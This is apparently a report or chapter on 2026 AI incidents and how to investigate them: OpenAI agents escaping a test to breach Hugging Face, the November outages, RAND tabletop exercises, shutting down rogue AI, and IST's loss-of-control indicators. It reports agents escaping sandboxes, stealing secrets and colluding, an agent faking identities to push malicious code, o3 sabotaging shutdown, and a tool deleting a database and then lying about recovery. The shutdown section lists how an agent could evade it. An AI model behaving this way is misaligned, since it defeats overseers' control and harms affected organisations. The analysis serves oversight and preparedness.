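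Rates can also change abruptly when agents influence one another. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests, and about 1,200 of them joined the message board. That is more than 1%, even if the total was close to 100,000. An estimate based on agents working alone would not have predicted this rate.

### METR's proposal for independent investigations

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, METR published a proposal for how outside researchers should investigate such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal, under which AI companies would log every case in which agents clearly violated people's intentions and investigate the most serious in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations, or at least review them closely. METR had already documented 44 incidents at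 several large developers in a May report.

An investigation would first establish what the agents did, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. It would then trace the behaviour to its origins in training and judge whether the company's remedies address those origins. METR also suggested ablation tests, in which researchers retrain a model without part of its training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. These tests would come closest to a but-for test of what training contributed.

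METR and Redwood Research agreed terms with OpenAI the next day, so the August investigation can be compared with the proposal:

| Access METR asked for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model |
| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | Transcripts covering a bit over 90% of activity on the message board |
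| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of training data | Outside the agreed scope |

A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the report's page on the forum LessWrong, doubted that the report was independent because OpenAI had "broad editorial control" over the text through its power to remove content. Another question in the discussion was why OpenAI had locked even its own researchers out of the model. There is a fair case for caution, since the model had escaped from one supposedly isolated environment and running it again would require trusting another. But a permanent lock would prevent anyone from testing the competing explanations of what the model did.

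METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They wrote that this pressure had influenced some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions. METR took no payment, but changing how investigators are paid wouldn't remove this pressure while companies can still refuse them access.

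Full investigations are also slow. METR expects one to take weeks or months and suggests publishing narrower findings first. OpenAI was still investigating during the August visits, and the outsiders' account changed substantially each time they returned. A quick first report is useful if readers treat it as provisional, but some will remember the first explanation and miss the correction.

Legal powers would solve part of the problem. Governments set up the investigation of the 2003 blackout, and regulators led the investigation of the flash crash, so the companies involved did not choose the questions or edit the findings. For AI incidents, outside investigators have so far gained access largely by invitation. Anthropic asked METR in September to investigate its three incidents, TechFeed reported, and METR's president gave written testimony to the US Senate that month on the Hugging Face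 attack and how to anticipate similar attacks.

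## The November 2026 outages: looking for a common cause

After the Hugging Face intrusion, investigators knew that AI agents had acted and had to work out why. Four months later people were asking something more basic. Seven large US organisations had computer failures within six days, and many people suspected a single hidden cause, perhaps an AI system. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, collected most of these details for the Associated Press:

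| Date | Organisation | Effect | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365 | Email, Teams and other services failed worldwide for about a day | A defect in a July update, exposed by heavy load |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | No departures nationwide for more than four hours | A router installation that flooded the network |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Delayed departures | None beyond a "system outage" |
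| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Delayed payments, including some involving other banks | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare unavailable | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Trouble signing in to its website and app | A "technical issue" |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | A classified internal network went offline | Routine maintenance, or security patching that went wrong |

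Reports disagree about when the Microsoft outage began. On 19 November Grantham-Philips and colleagues placed it "late last week", but their 25 November version gave 11 November. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, gives 12 November, which matches the first customer complaints in Kelly's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). The confusion may come from an earlier fault in Teams, Microsoft's messaging service. According to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), engineers received the main alert at about 03:20 on 13 November in eastern Australia (11:20 on 12 November in New York). Teams had failed about 15 hours earlier, on the evening of 11 November in the United States.

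### The Microsoft and FAA failures

Microsoft and the FAA have published much more about their failures than the other five organisations. In July, Microsoft updated its network gateways, the servers that pass users' requests to its services. The update contained a latent fault that, under heavy load, made processes queue for the same locked resource until the server stopped responding. Microsoft's load tests missed this because they ran on machines with fewer processor cores, where the queues were shorter, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026).

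The update ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Then the Teams fault moved extra traffic onto the gateways that carried email, while nearly 14% of their capacity was out of service and North American demand was at its daily peak. Stalled servers passed their traffic to healthy ones, which then stalled too. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateways had stopped responding, so each remaining one would have had to carry more than five times its normal share to handle all the traffic.

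The first symptom engineers saw was very high load, which could have meant a surge in demand or an attack. It took them about three hours to establish that traffic had not grown and that servers had disappeared. Restarting the servers helped little because waiting traffic overwhelmed them again, as in a metastable failure. The engineers also could not undo the update quickly, because their rollback tools were designed for recent changes.

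Microsoft's preliminary report attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue from the day before, but the company now attributes it to planned maintenance. It says the combination of conditions was normal and would have done no harm without the July defect.

At about 15:30 Eastern time on 13 November, communications became unstable at 17 of the 22 FAA centres that direct aircraft between airports. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reported that roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had destabilised the agency's ageing equipment. The FAA traced the attempts to radar equipment in Amarillo, Texas, and to a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, where its contractor L3Harris had been installing a router. The network recovered once L3Harris blocked both sites, and flights resumed at 20:15.

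The official explanation has since changed. On 14 November Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said a faulty router had caused the ground stop during routine maintenance (Boggs, 2026, *What caused the FAA ground stop?*). The router's maker replied that the device had "functioned as it was configured by the installer". On 30 November L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper wire to fibre. The next day the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, blamed a bad installation combined with a flaw in a fibre line (MPR News, 2026, *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*).

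These accounts largely agree on the mechanism, a flood of messages that started at a router, but not on who was responsible. The size of the disruption is also uncertain. The FAA counted 12,462 cancelled flights and cautioned that the ground stop had not directly caused all of them, while AFP's *How a router installation in rural Arkansas* gives 16,000.

### Public suspicion and official denial

Few of these details were available during the failures. *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related* (Allen, 2026) reports that "cyberattack" became the fourth most-searched term on Google. *What’s Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* (McMillan, 2026) quotes Doug Madory, an internet analyst at Infoblox, describing 36 hours of "hysteria".

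The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or malicious. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said in a television interview on 17 November, "This is not a cyber attack" (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). Secretary of State Marco Rubio repeated the denial the next day. The same day, ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) described public fear as still growing. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from "AI / agents".

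Clayton's denial is weak evidence because it came on the day the NSA's network failed. An official speaking that early could have truthfully reported no sign of an AI system at work even if one had been involved. OpenAI still believed it might be one of the victims six days after its own agents had first obtained Hugging Face's secrets. The denials were stronger evidence by the end of the month, when investigators had spent longer looking and the government and companies still reported no evidence of an attack.

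"Linked" could also mean either that the outages were a coordinated attack or that they had a common cause. Clayton rejected the idea of an attack, but in the same interview he attributed the failures to many organisations patching and upgrading old systems at about the same time.

### The odds of a coincidence

In the blog post *FAA, NSA, Banks, Apple Pay, Outages*, Sellers (2026) asked how likely it was that about eight such failures would happen by chance in six days. The answer depends heavily on which failures count.

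Suppose that there are 50 major outages a year, that they are independent, and that they are equally likely on any day. An average week then has λ = 50/52, or about 0.96. Under these assumptions the number of outages in a week follows the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *k* events is

e^(−λ) × λ^*k* / *k*!

The probabilities of zero to four outages add up to 99.7%, so the probability of five or more is about 0.3%. November had five major outages if United's and Marriott's troubles were too small to count as major.

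But 0.3% is the chance for a week that someone picked in advance. People asked about this week because it was unusual, and they would have asked about any other week like it. The chance that at least one of a year's 52 weeks has five or more outages is 1 − 0.9969⁵², or about 15%. Calendar weeks can also split a cluster, as they did this one, which ran from a Thursday to the following Tuesday. If the seven days can start on any day of the year, the chance rises to about a third.

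| Major outages a year | Size of cluster | In a given week | In at least one calendar week of the year | In any seven days in a row (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 or more | 0.01% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 50 | 5 or more | 0.3% | 15% | 34% |
| 100 | 5 or more | 4.6% | 91% | over 95% |
| 50 | 7 or more | 0.007% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 100 | 7 or more | 0.4% | 17% | 40% |

These six days can look like a freak event or like something to expect every year, depending on which failures count. The same definition has to apply to the six days and to the yearly rate. Counting all seven failures means including sign-in trouble at a hotel chain, and there must be far more than 50 failures of that size in a year. Sellers also mentioned the human-resources company Workday, the broker Charles Schwab and a weather-alert service. Adding them makes the cluster bigger but also requires a much higher yearly rate.

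Actual outage rates are hard to find. Microsoft 365 alone had at least two other long outages in 2026. Messageware, which sells software for Microsoft's email servers, reported one on 31 August that took about 48 hours to fully resolve, and CRN's *Microsoft 365 Nine-Hour-Plus Outage* covers another. If 20 companies and agencies of similar prominence each had three outages a year, there would be 60 a year in total, but most of them probably have fewer.

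The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, publishes a yearly analysis of outages. CRN quotes its warning that demand for AI is straining power and cooling. Surveys of operators help explain why data centres fail, but the share of operators who had an outage can't be converted into a weekly count of failures that make national news.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, even without a hidden cause. A failure at one bank delays payments at others, and many companies install updates on the same monthly schedule. News reports of outages also cluster. After the flights stopped, journalists were looking for outages, so Marriott's sign-in problem got attention it would hardly have received in October. Chance clusters are therefore more common than the table suggests.

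So coincidence is a reasonable explanation. The cluster is some evidence for a shared factor, but an attack, bad code or hurried patching would each explain it about equally well. Choosing between them requires evidence about the individual failures.

### A hidden attack or an AI system acting alone

The case for an attack rested mostly on timing and on the importance of the targets. Nobody has published the kind of evidence that tied OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face, such as matching stolen credentials. An attacker, human or AI, would also have needed access to several unrelated private networks, one of them classified.

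Microsoft's and the FAA's explanations weaken the theory further, much as finding the alarm bug weakened the case against the Blaster worm in 2003. No intruder is needed to explain why a defective update failed under load or why a new router flooded an old network. In principle, someone could have planted the July defect, but they could not have counted on Teams failing while 14% of capacity was missing.

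For most of the other failures, the organisation concerned has given the public at most one sentence of explanation. The explanations "a software bug" and "a technical issue" are probably true, but a company might also give them before it had finished investigating. An attack on one of these organisations is therefore harder to rule out than an attack on all seven.

### Careless use of AI-written code

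Allen, a software engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that the outages were "absolutely related", though not through a cyberattack. He blamed excitement about AI, which he thought had led executives to make bad decisions, weakened the government's security and made engineers less careful. He admitted approving code that he should have reviewed more thoroughly.

In the AFP report *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (2026), Kalle Lyytinen of Case Western Reserve University said that companies are cutting the staff who maintain their systems and replacing some of them with AI. Fewer people then understand how the whole system fits together, so faults take longer to find. This could lengthen even an outage caused by human error.

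The argument plausibly describes a trend, but no public evidence connects AI-written code to any of the seven failures. The FAA's trouble began with an equipment installation. Microsoft's defect was the kind that careless reviewers miss, but programmers made similar mistakes long before AI wrote code. The bug in FirstEnergy's alarm system, for example, also involved processes competing for the same data. Tests on the wrong hardware would have missed Microsoft's defect whether a person or an AI had written it.

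Microsoft's denial doesn't quite answer Allen. Its statement about "AI / agents" could mean that no agent took an action that started the outage, or that AI had no part in writing the July update, and Microsoft has not said which. As in Amazon's dispute over "user error", a company can deny that AI played one role without ruling out others.

### The rush to patch flaws that AI had found

The remaining explanation, hurried security updates, has the most official support. AI tools had become very good at finding security flaws, and organisations were rushing to fix the flaws before attackers could use them. In October AI helped to uncover serious vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, and the urgent updates that followed caused some limited outages. That month also brought "another new record for Microsoft patches", according to Zero Day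 Initiative's *The October 2026 Security Update Review* (2026). Microsoft's November release, just before the outages, fixed 1,235 flaws, according to Nair's *Microsoft Fixes 1235 Security Vulnerabilities And 1 Zero-Day Vulnerability* (2026).

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that AI was creating "enormous pressure" to patch systems immediately and often all at once. He thought the evidence so far pointed to legitimate security work, but said investigators still had to determine what had happened.

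The link is clearest at the NSA. The agency described a "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" and did not mention patches. Clayton told Fox News that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up", including at the NSA that day. Both accounts can be true, because installing patches is a normal part of maintenance. But "routine" suggests work the agency would have done anyway, while Clayton described a response to a particular alert. If the NSA would have taken the same systems down on 17 November without the alert, the alert was not a but-for cause.

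Elsewhere the evidence is thin:

- Microsoft's July update came months before the PHP alert. It fixed an earlier problem, but Microsoft has not said whether that was a security flaw or how anyone found it. The planned maintenance that reduced capacity in November might have included patching, and Microsoft has not said that either.
- The FAA was replacing copper lines and old equipment, which it had reason to do whatever AI tools found.
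- Apple blamed an internal update without describing its purpose.
- JPMorgan Chase, United and Marriott have not mentioned patching in their public explanations.

AI also helped to find a serious flaw in Java, another widely used language. US authorities urged organisations on 17 November to install the fix, too late for it to explain most of the failures.

Clayton's account of the NSA is therefore the only direct public link between AI-found flaws and any of the seven outages. He and Warner extended the explanation to the rest without naming a patch that went wrong at any of them. The experts AFP quoted also cited other shared conditions, including old infrastructure, dependence on a few cloud providers and too little spending on maintenance. Those conditions were just as bad in September, so they help explain why such failures happen but not why so many came in one week. The patching explanation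 also doesn't fully account for the timing, though it does so better, because the pressure had been building for months.

### How AI can be a common cause without acting

Hurried patching could still cause a cluster of outages that no one could detect from a single postmortem. Suppose 500 large organisations each install four major updates a month, and one update in 500 causes an outage big enough for the national news. They would have four such outages a month. If flaws found by AI double the number of updates, and shorter testing doubles the risk of each one, the total rises to 16 a month, and the chance of five or more in a given week rises from about 0.3% to about 31%.

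In this example (all the figures are invented), the outages have no component in common. One organisation finds a bad setting, another finds a server that won't restart, and each can honestly report that its failure was unrelated to the others. The common cause shows up only in the rate of outages. To detect it, someone would have to compare organisations that patched quickly with similar ones that waited, or check whether outages follow large patch releases more often than by chance. No one has published such a comparison for November.

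Whether to call these outages "AI-caused" depends on what the label is for. If Clayton is right about the NSA, AI tools helped find the PHP flaws, people issued an alert, other people installed the patches, and some systems failed to restart. The discovery probably passes the but-for test, but so do the original mistake in PHP and whatever prevented the systems from restarting.

A measure of AI's overall effect on the reliability of computer systems should include both the outage and the break-ins that patching prevented. The break-ins are much harder to count, and the net effect might well be positive. The outage doesn't belong in an estimate of how often AI systems escape human control, because no AI system disobeyed anyone or took an action that people needed to stop. Better sandboxes and closer monitoring of agents would not have prevented the outage, but testing whether servers restart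 and patching them in stages might have.

An incident database could prevent much of the argument by recording whether AI took the harmful action, wrote the faulty code, gave bad advice or only created the pressure to change something. If the database had only a single "AI-related" box, the NSA outage and the attack on Hugging Face would count as the same kind of event.

AI's distant role still matters to anyone looking for early signs of catastrophe. If AI tools find flaws faster than organisations can safely fix them, a hospital or power company has to choose between leaving a known flaw open and installing a patch it has barely tested. If either choice goes wrong often enough, it could do great harm without any AI system misbehaving. The early signs would be growing patch backlogs and more failed updates, which a team monitoring AI agents would have no reason to check.

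### The intrusion at the CIA

On 24 November, a week after the last of these outages, a person familiar with the incident told the Associated Press that a cyberattack had breached an unclassified system at the Central Intelligence Agency. The system handled open-source intelligence, which is gathered from public and commercial sources. The person said the breach had exposed nothing classified and the problem was resolved. It was not clear who was responsible or what information they had obtained, and the government did not connect the breach with the outages.

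Attacks like this are harder to spot when ordinary faults are common. Suppose a security team sees ten unexplained failures a month, nine faults and one attack. If hurried updates quadruple the faults, the team sees 37 failures and still one attack. The chance that any given failure is an attack falls from 10% to under 3%, so an engineer who blames a bad patch is right more often than before.

The team also has less time for each case. If it can properly investigate 15 failures a month, it could previously examine all ten. Now, if it chooses at random, it has about a 41% chance of examining the one that matters. McMillan reported that incident responders, the specialists companies call in after a suspected attack, had so much work in November that they were turning clients away. He also said the constant updates made real threats hard to distinguish from the work of fixing them. An intruder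 can cause systems to go offline, restart and behave oddly afterwards, but so can a large patching effort.

Choosing cases by their symptoms would work better than choosing at random. A bad patch can crash a server, but it is unlikely to copy private files to an outside account or use an employee's password from an unfamiliar place. Hugging Face caught its intruder by combining such signals, none of which was convincing alone. The method is less reliable during a rush to patch, because administrators are also logging in at odd hours with powerful accounts and changing many machines at once.

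## RAND's simulated AI attack: choosing a response before the cause is known

Nobody had to retaliate for the outages of November 2026, so engineers could take weeks to explain them. A government whose citizens are dying in a cyberattack may have to respond within days, before anyone has identified the attacker. RAND, a US public policy research organisation, used a tabletop exercise called Robot Insurgency to test how officials might respond in that position. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise.

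### The exercise

RAND held the runs over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each lasted two hours and had a different group of 11 to 14 players. The players took the roles of the National Security Council's principals, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis.

In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. US intelligence agencies can't say who is responsible, but the players must advise the president anyway.

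The second turn is set a week later. Investigators have traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents that are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

### Suspects and responses

In every run the players discussed who was behind the attack, because their advice depended on the answer. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war that would require a forceful response, to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. An attack by terrorists might call for a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If an AI system was out of control, the United States would need China's rapid cooperation to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The players thought they would have to choose, because it would be very difficult to mobilise against China while working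 closely with it.

RAND did not set out the cost of choosing wrongly, but the responses imply it:

| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured | Cost if the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| China | Military mobilisation | The US risks war with a country that did not attack it. It also loses China's help against terrorists or, worse, against AI agents that are still spreading. |
| Terrorists | Broad coalition, with China if possible | If China did it, the attacker learns what investigators know. If AI agents did it, they spread while the coalition looks for human culprits. |
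| AI system out of control | Rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks | If China did it, the US shares its defence plans with the attacker and delays its military preparations. If terrorists did it, the lockdown disrupts the economy and they remain free. |

Because these mistakes are not equally harmful, the best response is not always the one that fits the most likely suspect. Suppose the only suspects are China and an AI system, mobilising against an innocent China does 100 units of harm, and cooperating with a guilty China does 50 (both figures are invented). If there is a 60% chance that China did it, the expected harm is 40 from mobilising and 30 from cooperating. Cooperating is therefore better, even though China is the more likely attacker. Mobilising is better only if the chance that China did it exceeds two-thirds.

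Officials could also wait for better evidence. If each day of delay adds 5 units of loss and the evidence will eventually reveal the cause, waiting up to six days is better than guessing. Six days might not be long enough, since it took nine days to identify OpenAI's agents after they first obtained Hugging Face's secrets.

Smith and colleagues found that uncertainty about further attacks pushed players towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive measures that were themselves disruptive. Officials may feel the most pressure to act when nobody knows who carried out the first attack, because further attacks are then hardest to rule out.

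### Measures that suit any attacker

The players also looked for "no-regret" responses, which would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

Such measures are useful partly because they give officials more time to identify the cause. If isolating data centres cut the daily harm from delay in the example from 5 units to 2, officials could justify waiting 15 days instead of six.

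"No-regret" is too strong a term. Isolating a data centre cuts off the hospitals and businesses that depend on it, and the players wanted estimates of the side effects of emergency measures. China might interpret a sudden effort to protect US military communications as preparation for war.

In every run, players also doubted that the United States could shut down vulnerable machines and control systems on a large scale. They did not know which of these were most at risk or which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they relied on the government's general list of critical sectors.

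### What the players lacked

The players wanted a reliable way to find out who had built or owned the agents, and whether the attack was deliberate or accidental. They noted that most AI expertise is in private companies, and that the government would depend on the owners of affected networks for information. Shutting down robots and vehicles would require help from their manufacturers, many of them abroad. The players also wanted communications that an AI system could not compromise, and backup systems for finance, food and health care.

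In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the agents but was unsure how. Suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data centre to electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Michael Vermeer, who co-wrote the report on the exercise, examined such options in a separate RAND paper and concluded that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI system that has spread worldwide. Shutting down parts of the internet would severely disrupt essential services and probably leave some routes open. An AI program built to hunt the agents is still speculative and might itself get out of control.

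All four groups wanted cooperation with China and thought that setting up a private channel before any crisis would help. The US and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to create a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", in the Chinese wording quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each government should be able to warn the other quickly when one of its own country's models is involved in a serious incident. But by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

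Such a channel would be less useful while China was still a suspect, because China would deny responsibility whether or not it was guilty. Computer logs from attacks inside China would be better evidence than a denial, if US investigators could check them against their own logs.

### How much the exercise can show

The exercise is weak evidence of what a real government would do. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of those played in the same run. Another run had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. RAND's later exercise on AI-made viruses had ten runs and 119 participants (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*).

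RAND's analysts picked out common themes from notes on the discussions. Smith and colleagues report what "many" or "some" players thought, but not how many favoured each response. They also made small changes to the scenario between runs.

A more serious limit is that RAND told the players in the second turn that AI agents were responsible. Real investigators would probably give a likelihood and might later revise it. The exercise was also part of a series on crises caused by advanced AI, which gave players a reason to suspect AI from the start. Officials in a real crisis might suspect a hostile state first, because states often attack computer systems and no AI system has yet done anything on this scale. They would then risk making the first mistake in the table, mobilising against the wrong country.

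Girven, also of RAND, says the series is meant for preparedness rather than prediction. The main finding is useful for that purpose because it depends more on the responses themselves than on who was playing. But the responses may be more compatible than the players believed, since a government could put its forces on alert while still exchanging technical data with China. The exercise also doesn't show that faster attribution would have improved the players' decisions. RAND suggested that future runs might let players identify the attacker quickly, which would help test this.

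### The European exercises

In 2026 RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, reported on similar exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session in each country, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model funded by the players' own government, for large-scale cyberattacks.

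These officials had a much clearer idea of the cause than RAND's American players did at first, but they still spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Nobody had agreed beforehand on when a series of AI-enabled attacks becomes a national crisis. The officials also had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT's risks independently, so they relied on what its developer chose to share.

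The developer had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, much as Amazon had an interest in whether people blamed its Kiro agent for an outage. The government in the exercise had a similar interest, because acting against a company it had publicly backed meant admitting its own failure. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer could no longer contain the problem.

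The officials wanted their own technical experts, and they wanted thresholds for escalation to be agreed in advance. A threshold based on effects, such as the number of hospitals offline, could trigger no-regret measures before anyone had found the cause. The scenario involved criminals misusing AI, so it did not test how officials would recognise a system that nobody controlled. Relying on the developer could be even riskier with such a system, because the developer might not know what the system was doing.

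### Stopping an AI system after identifying it

Even a correct attribution may not allow quick action. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper, considered what would happen if the US government decided to stop an AI system by cutting its electricity. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and lawfully. Cutting power is the last of six steps in their account:

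| Step | Who would take it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or the company using the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' computers |
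| Shut down the data centre | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or has itself been compromised |
| Force a network disconnection | Network companies and data-centre operators | One connection remains, or the legal powers prove inadequate |
| Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system has access to computers abroad |

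Often the early steps would be enough, because the developer runs the system and wants to stop it, as OpenAI did on 19 July 2026. Colgan and colleagues therefore describe a harder, hypothetical case. A medium-sized firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on rented computers. The agent breaks into hundreds of organisations, including hospitals and utilities, while sending the firm falsified logs. The original developer can't shut down the adapted agent because it doesn't control it.

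Officials would first have to find the computers running the agent. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the agent could be in any of many small data centres. Large AI systems also run across many machines, so there is "no single plug to pull", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

Cutting the grid connection would probably not stop the agent immediately either. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost grid power and kept running on backup power. Suppose a site has fuel for 48 hours and the model's files take up one terabyte. A connection of one gigabit a second can send those files in a little over two hours, so the agent would have time to send about 20 copies if it could reach its own files and nobody had cut the network. It would also need suitable computers to run the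 copies. The paper's case for cutting power applies only to agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere.

Officials have mainly used emergency powers over electricity to keep it flowing. The US Department of Energy has used them to stop utilities from closing old coal plants, according to *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026). An October 2026 emergency order let a power distributor switch large customers to backup supplies if necessary, according to *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026). Switching a data centre to backup power relieves the grid but leaves its computers running. The grid coordinator PJM has said that it lacks the authority to curtail power to data centres and would need state governments to cooperate, according to a report reposted on Slashdot. If the companies involved won't act voluntarily,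 Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts, which takes time.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would fill part of this gap. It would require large AI companies to stay able to shut down their systems, and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so in an emergency. A company could appeal, but it would have to obey in the meantime or face fines of up to $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the bill was still in committee at the end of November.

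The Secretary could issue such an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended behaviour by a powerful AI system that kills at least ten people. RAND's first turn includes 26 deaths, but the Secretary could not order a shutdown on that ground until investigators had linked them to such a system. The order would also go to a company, which might not control every copy of the system. In the Brown example, the firm running the agent would be exempt unless it had earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, and the developer could not carry out the order.

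The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the attack on Hugging Face began inside such a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The Secretary could argue that the agents had left the test once they broke into another company, but OpenAI could dispute this.

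## Warning systems for loss of control: what they could detect

A government can order a shutdown only after someone has recognised that an AI system is out of control. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, proposed watching for this with a method adapted from military intelligence. During the Cold War, US analysts listed what an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as massing equipment, and then looked for evidence of it. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies the same method to AI.

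### Seven indicators and six levels

In their terms, an indicator is a type of behaviour that could signal progress towards loss of control, and an indication is a documented case of it. They propose seven indicators:

- **Scheming:** secretly pursuing goals that nobody intended while appearing to behave well.
- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable people or poorly supervised settings.
- **Deception:** creating false beliefs through untrue statements or omissions.
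- **Self-preservation:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, permissions or outside help beyond the permitted limits.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing a wrong goal that happened to match the right one in training.
- **Model and behaviour drift:** gradually losing good behaviour over months of use.

They report indications of all seven, drawing on known incidents, four closed meetings with AI companies and researchers, interviews and two crisis exercises. In 79 of 100 trials in one set of experiments, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a program meant to shut it down. Another indication came in 2025, when an AI coding tool wiped a company's live database, then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely told its operator that the data could not be restored.

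Some indicators cover behaviour too common to be much of a warning. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues treat insecure AI-written code as goal misgeneralisation, and cite research that found vulnerabilities in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. A sign that appears in one harmless case in eight is weak evidence that a system has escaped control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also give no hit rate or false-alarm rate for any indicator.

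The scale has six levels, although they call it five:

| Level | Name | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | High | Consistent patterns across different uses; two or more indicators in the same system; growing frequency or sophistication |
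| 4 | Severe | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Emergency | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale |

The scale does not set out what anyone should do at each level. In February its authors took no position on which level the world had reached, and warned that by level 4 the systems involved might already be in wide use.

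### Level 2 for the summer 2026 incidents

The incidents of summer 2026 were a useful test, because IST had published its list before they came to light. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, dated 6 August 2026, the institute rated three sets of incidents together. Two of these were the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's runs that had reached live systems. In one of those runs, a software package that Claude had published ran on fifteen computers whose owners had no connection to the test.

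The third set came from hacking tests in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had given agents access to the internet. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer recognised the attempt and refused. By IST's count, a Claude Mythos 5 agent took 15 of the 17 unsanctioned actions in the tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

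IST's reasons for level 2 were that the behaviour had moved from test environments to production systems and that all the cases pointed to the same indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition.

The institute's own scale would support a higher rating. The institute found two indicators in the Hugging Face attack, resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation, which meets a condition for level 3. It also noted that earlier OpenAI models had met the same sandbox weakness and given up, so the attack seems to show the growing sophistication described in level 3. It found three indicators in the case of the invented identities, which meets a condition for level 4. The scale doesn't make clear whether a case must meet all the conditions for a level or only some of them. But there is also a case for level 1, since every incident began in a controlled test.

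Level 2 is still defensible. The incidents were few, they happened while some safeguards were off, and the agents seemed to be acting to finish their tasks rather than to gain power for its own sake. AISI found no evidence that its incident caused harm. But if the same events can fit four different levels, governments can't safely tie automatic measures to the scale.

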